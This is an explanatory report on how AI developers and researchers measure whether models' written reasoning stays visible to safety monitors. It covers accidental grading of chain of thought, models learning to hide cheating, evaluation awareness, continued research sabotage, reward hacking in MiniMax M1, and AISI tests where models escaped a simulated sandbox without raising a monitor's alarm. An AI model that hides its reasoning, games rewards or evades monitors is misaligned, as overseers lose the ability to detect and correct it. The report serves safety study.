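|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Damage to reasoning in general | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| Damage only to rare statements | 3% | 95% | 4% |

The total probability of damage falls from 20% to about 5%. Most of what remains is damage that the score could not have detected, which has become slightly more likely. The reviewer guessed there was about a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying.

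Even then, monitors would probably catch the model if it took a harmful action, because it would reason about its actions as openly as before. Developers would mainly lose evidence about the model's goals. They might then miss a warning sign and train later models on the model's transcripts.

This evidence is more convincing the more one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found the analysis very reasonable if one assumes that the missing information would support it, but "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes that OpenAI reported selectively.

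### Why the accidents do not settle the question

The claim about obfuscation is that a model will learn to hide its cheating if cheating increases its reward, admitting to it in writing reduces it, and the model can still cheat without the admission. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, researchers deliberately created these conditions and could count the cheating by running the original tests. For the accidents, nobody has reported how often the graded attempts contained cheating, or whether the graders penalised a model for admitting it.

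A grader might even ignore a confession it reads if it is instructed only to judge whether a spreadsheet is correct. Training would then not reward the model for hiding anything. So when reasoning stays transparent after accidental grading, the training pressure may have been too weak to change it or may have rewarded something else. The rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant comes closest to a controlled comparison, but it can only test the pressure that happened to be present.

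If Mythos Preview's reasoning had clearly become less open, that result would have been just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic would still have had to separate the effect of the error from the effects of a more capable model, new training tasks and new data.

Comparing tasks within one model might help show whether the grading had an effect. A reader of Redwood's post wondered whether Anthropic's models control their reasoning differently on the three kinds of task affected by the 8% error than on software tasks, which were not affected. A clear difference in the expected direction would be evidence of an effect. No difference would be less informative, because Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that hiding can carry over to tasks on which nobody penalised the models.

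### Monitorability before and since

OpenAI's 2025 study of monitorability gives a baseline. Guan and colleagues needed a score that allowed fair comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates. Accuracy would not work, because a monitor that never flags anything looks accurate when misbehaviour is rare. They instead multiplied the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches (the true positive rate, TPR) by the share of other attempts that it correctly leaves alone (the true negative rate, TNR):

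$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags nothing or everything scores 0. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of other behaviour scores 0.72.

Most of the models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable by this measure. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only the actions and final answers. In the tests where a model could clearly misbehave, the researchers found almost all the real misses in the broken-tools tasks described earlier. They attributed the other misses they examined to wrong labels.

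They also compared models from different companies on the tests that needed no tools. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best trade-off between monitorability and length of reasoning, followed by GPT-5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. The Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as o3 and o4-mini. The researchers could not include the Claude 4 models or Google's recent Gemini models, because their makers show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning.

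The finding most relevant to the accidents is that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded results, had not yet made reasoning much less useful to a monitor, even at the largest scale OpenAI was then using. A flawed reward alone could have that effect in the small models that Anwar and colleagues trained, but they had designed the tasks so that the flaw was easy to exploit.

A year later, the UK institute AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

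The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes. The report also states that recent models were better at leaving out content when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. AISI measured this only under explicit instructions and has no data on how often it happens in ordinary use.

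In another test, AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model from an unnamed developer, which AISI calls DERWENT, reached 32%.

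These percentages exclude refusals. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards off. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, which fits the earlier evidence that long, difficult misbehaviour is harder to hide.

AISI and OpenAI measured different things, so AISI's results do not show that OpenAI's score has fallen. OpenAI's score records how well a monitor predicts specific behaviour. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" more broadly, to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from any available evidence. A model that can solve harder problems without written reasoning can still write openly when it does reason in writing, but it has more opportunities to misbehave without writing anything for a monitor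 to read.

### Other reasons for silence

All of AISI's findings could occur without a model having learned concealment from a grader. A more capable model can do more steps internally, so it needs to write fewer of them down. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview performs slightly better when given meaningless filler, such as a sequence of numbers, in place of its reasoning. The filler lets the network do more computation, but it does not let one step build on another as written reasoning does.

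Awareness of being tested is another reason why a model's behaviour may not match its written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing so. Researchers found the suspicion by examining the model's internal activity. Accidental grading could have taught the model to keep such thoughts out of its text, but a model can also recognise a test immediately and have no need to write about it.

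Later models show more of this awareness. It influenced Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, and for earlier models cheema gives 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. When a model behaves better because it suspects a test, the developer's results are misleading, even if the model's chain of thought has never been under pressure. AISI also found that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether someone was monitoring them.

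A model's reasoning can also disagree with its output without being obfuscated. The notes titled *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* describe a test in which models had to continue a task that already contained small acts of research sabotage. The final Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. In those cases, Mythos Preview's output was much more likely to disagree with its reasoning than the other models' output was. If the sabotage is visible in the reasoning but hidden in the output, a CoT monitor can detect it, as developers intend.

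Rewards for a model's output may spill over into its reasoning, and this may matter more than the disclosed errors in training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that training has caused this, but mostly not through those errors. Claude models do not separate their thinking sharply from their output and sometimes think in the output itself, so rewards for a polished output would also polish the thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low score in OpenAI's comparison is consistent with Greenblatt's guess.

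Models can also inherit habits from older ones. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from previous Claude models. Those models had imitated earlier ones, going back to models that Anthropic had given some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs. Redwood's reviewer thinks that inheritance and spillover could each easily have a larger effect than the small amount of accidental grading, and that activists and companies should not focus on the grading alone.

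A model's design may also affect how much of its reasoning it writes down. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) relays a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argued that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible. A model built this way would write less even if training had never penalized it for what it wrote.

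### What developers say about grading reasoning

Anthropic states that it does not train against any monitor that reads the chain of thought or the model's internal activity, with two exceptions. The first is the technical error. The second is that some of the older transcripts Mythos Preview was trained to imitate had been through filters with access to the reasoning.

Filtering involves no reward, but it can have a similar effect. Take 1,000 transcripts, of which 900 are honest, 90 contain a hack that the model describes openly and 10 contain a hack that it does not mention. A filter that removes 95% of the open hacks and 5% of everything else leaves this:

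| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 900 | 855 |
| Open hacks | 90 | 4.5 |
| Silent hacks | 10 | 9.5 |
| Silent share of all hacks | 10% | 68% |

Training a model to imitate the filtered transcripts exposes it to far fewer hacks, but in two thirds of those that remain, the reasoning does not mention the hack. Anthropic has not said what criteria its filters used, so the real effect could be much smaller.

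Anthropic also keeps its main monitors and audits out of training. When one of them reveals a problem, researchers build a separate, simple test that recreates it, then use a third set of data to fix it, so the monitors can still serve as an independent check. The company had a practical reason for caution. Its training monitor caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, but when Mythos Preview could repeatedly rewrite the transcripts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks that the monitor had reliably detected fell below the threshold for a serious problem.

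After early users inside Anthropic saw Mythos Preview exceed its permissions, the company added training tasks that directly penalised this. The tasks gave no reward for finishing the work, because such a reward could have favoured a more covert version of the same behaviour. Withholding that reward removes the advantage that silent cheating had in the earlier worked example, where a model earned its reward by passing tests.

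OpenAI still publicly advises against strong pressure on the chain of thought, and its detection system should help it follow that advice. Korbak and colleagues had gone further, asking developers to consider how all their decisions affect monitorability. A ban on grading the chain of thought does not cover filtered transcripts, spillover from the output, or a new design that needs less text.

Developers of open-weight models disclose more about their training recipes but often leave out whether training graded the reasoning. DeepSeek said its harmlessness grader read the reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen team removed example transcripts whose reasoning showed guesswork or contradicted the answer, but did not say whether the later preference training graded the reasoning. Zhipu's account of GLM-4.5 and Nvidia's of Llama Nemotron are also unclear on this point. Moonshot heavily penalised long reasoning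 in Kimi K2, which can push a model to leave out steps regardless of their content.

MiniMax, another Chinese company, openly trained the chain of thought of its M1 model against a learned reward model. The reward model favoured long reasoning, and M1 learned to exploit this by writing more, so MiniMax had to recalibrate the reward model repeatedly during training. This is a case of reward hacking through the chain of thought in a released model, under deliberate and heavy training pressure. However, MiniMax did not test whether M1 had also stopped writing about its cheating. Outside researchers could run that test, because anyone can download the model.
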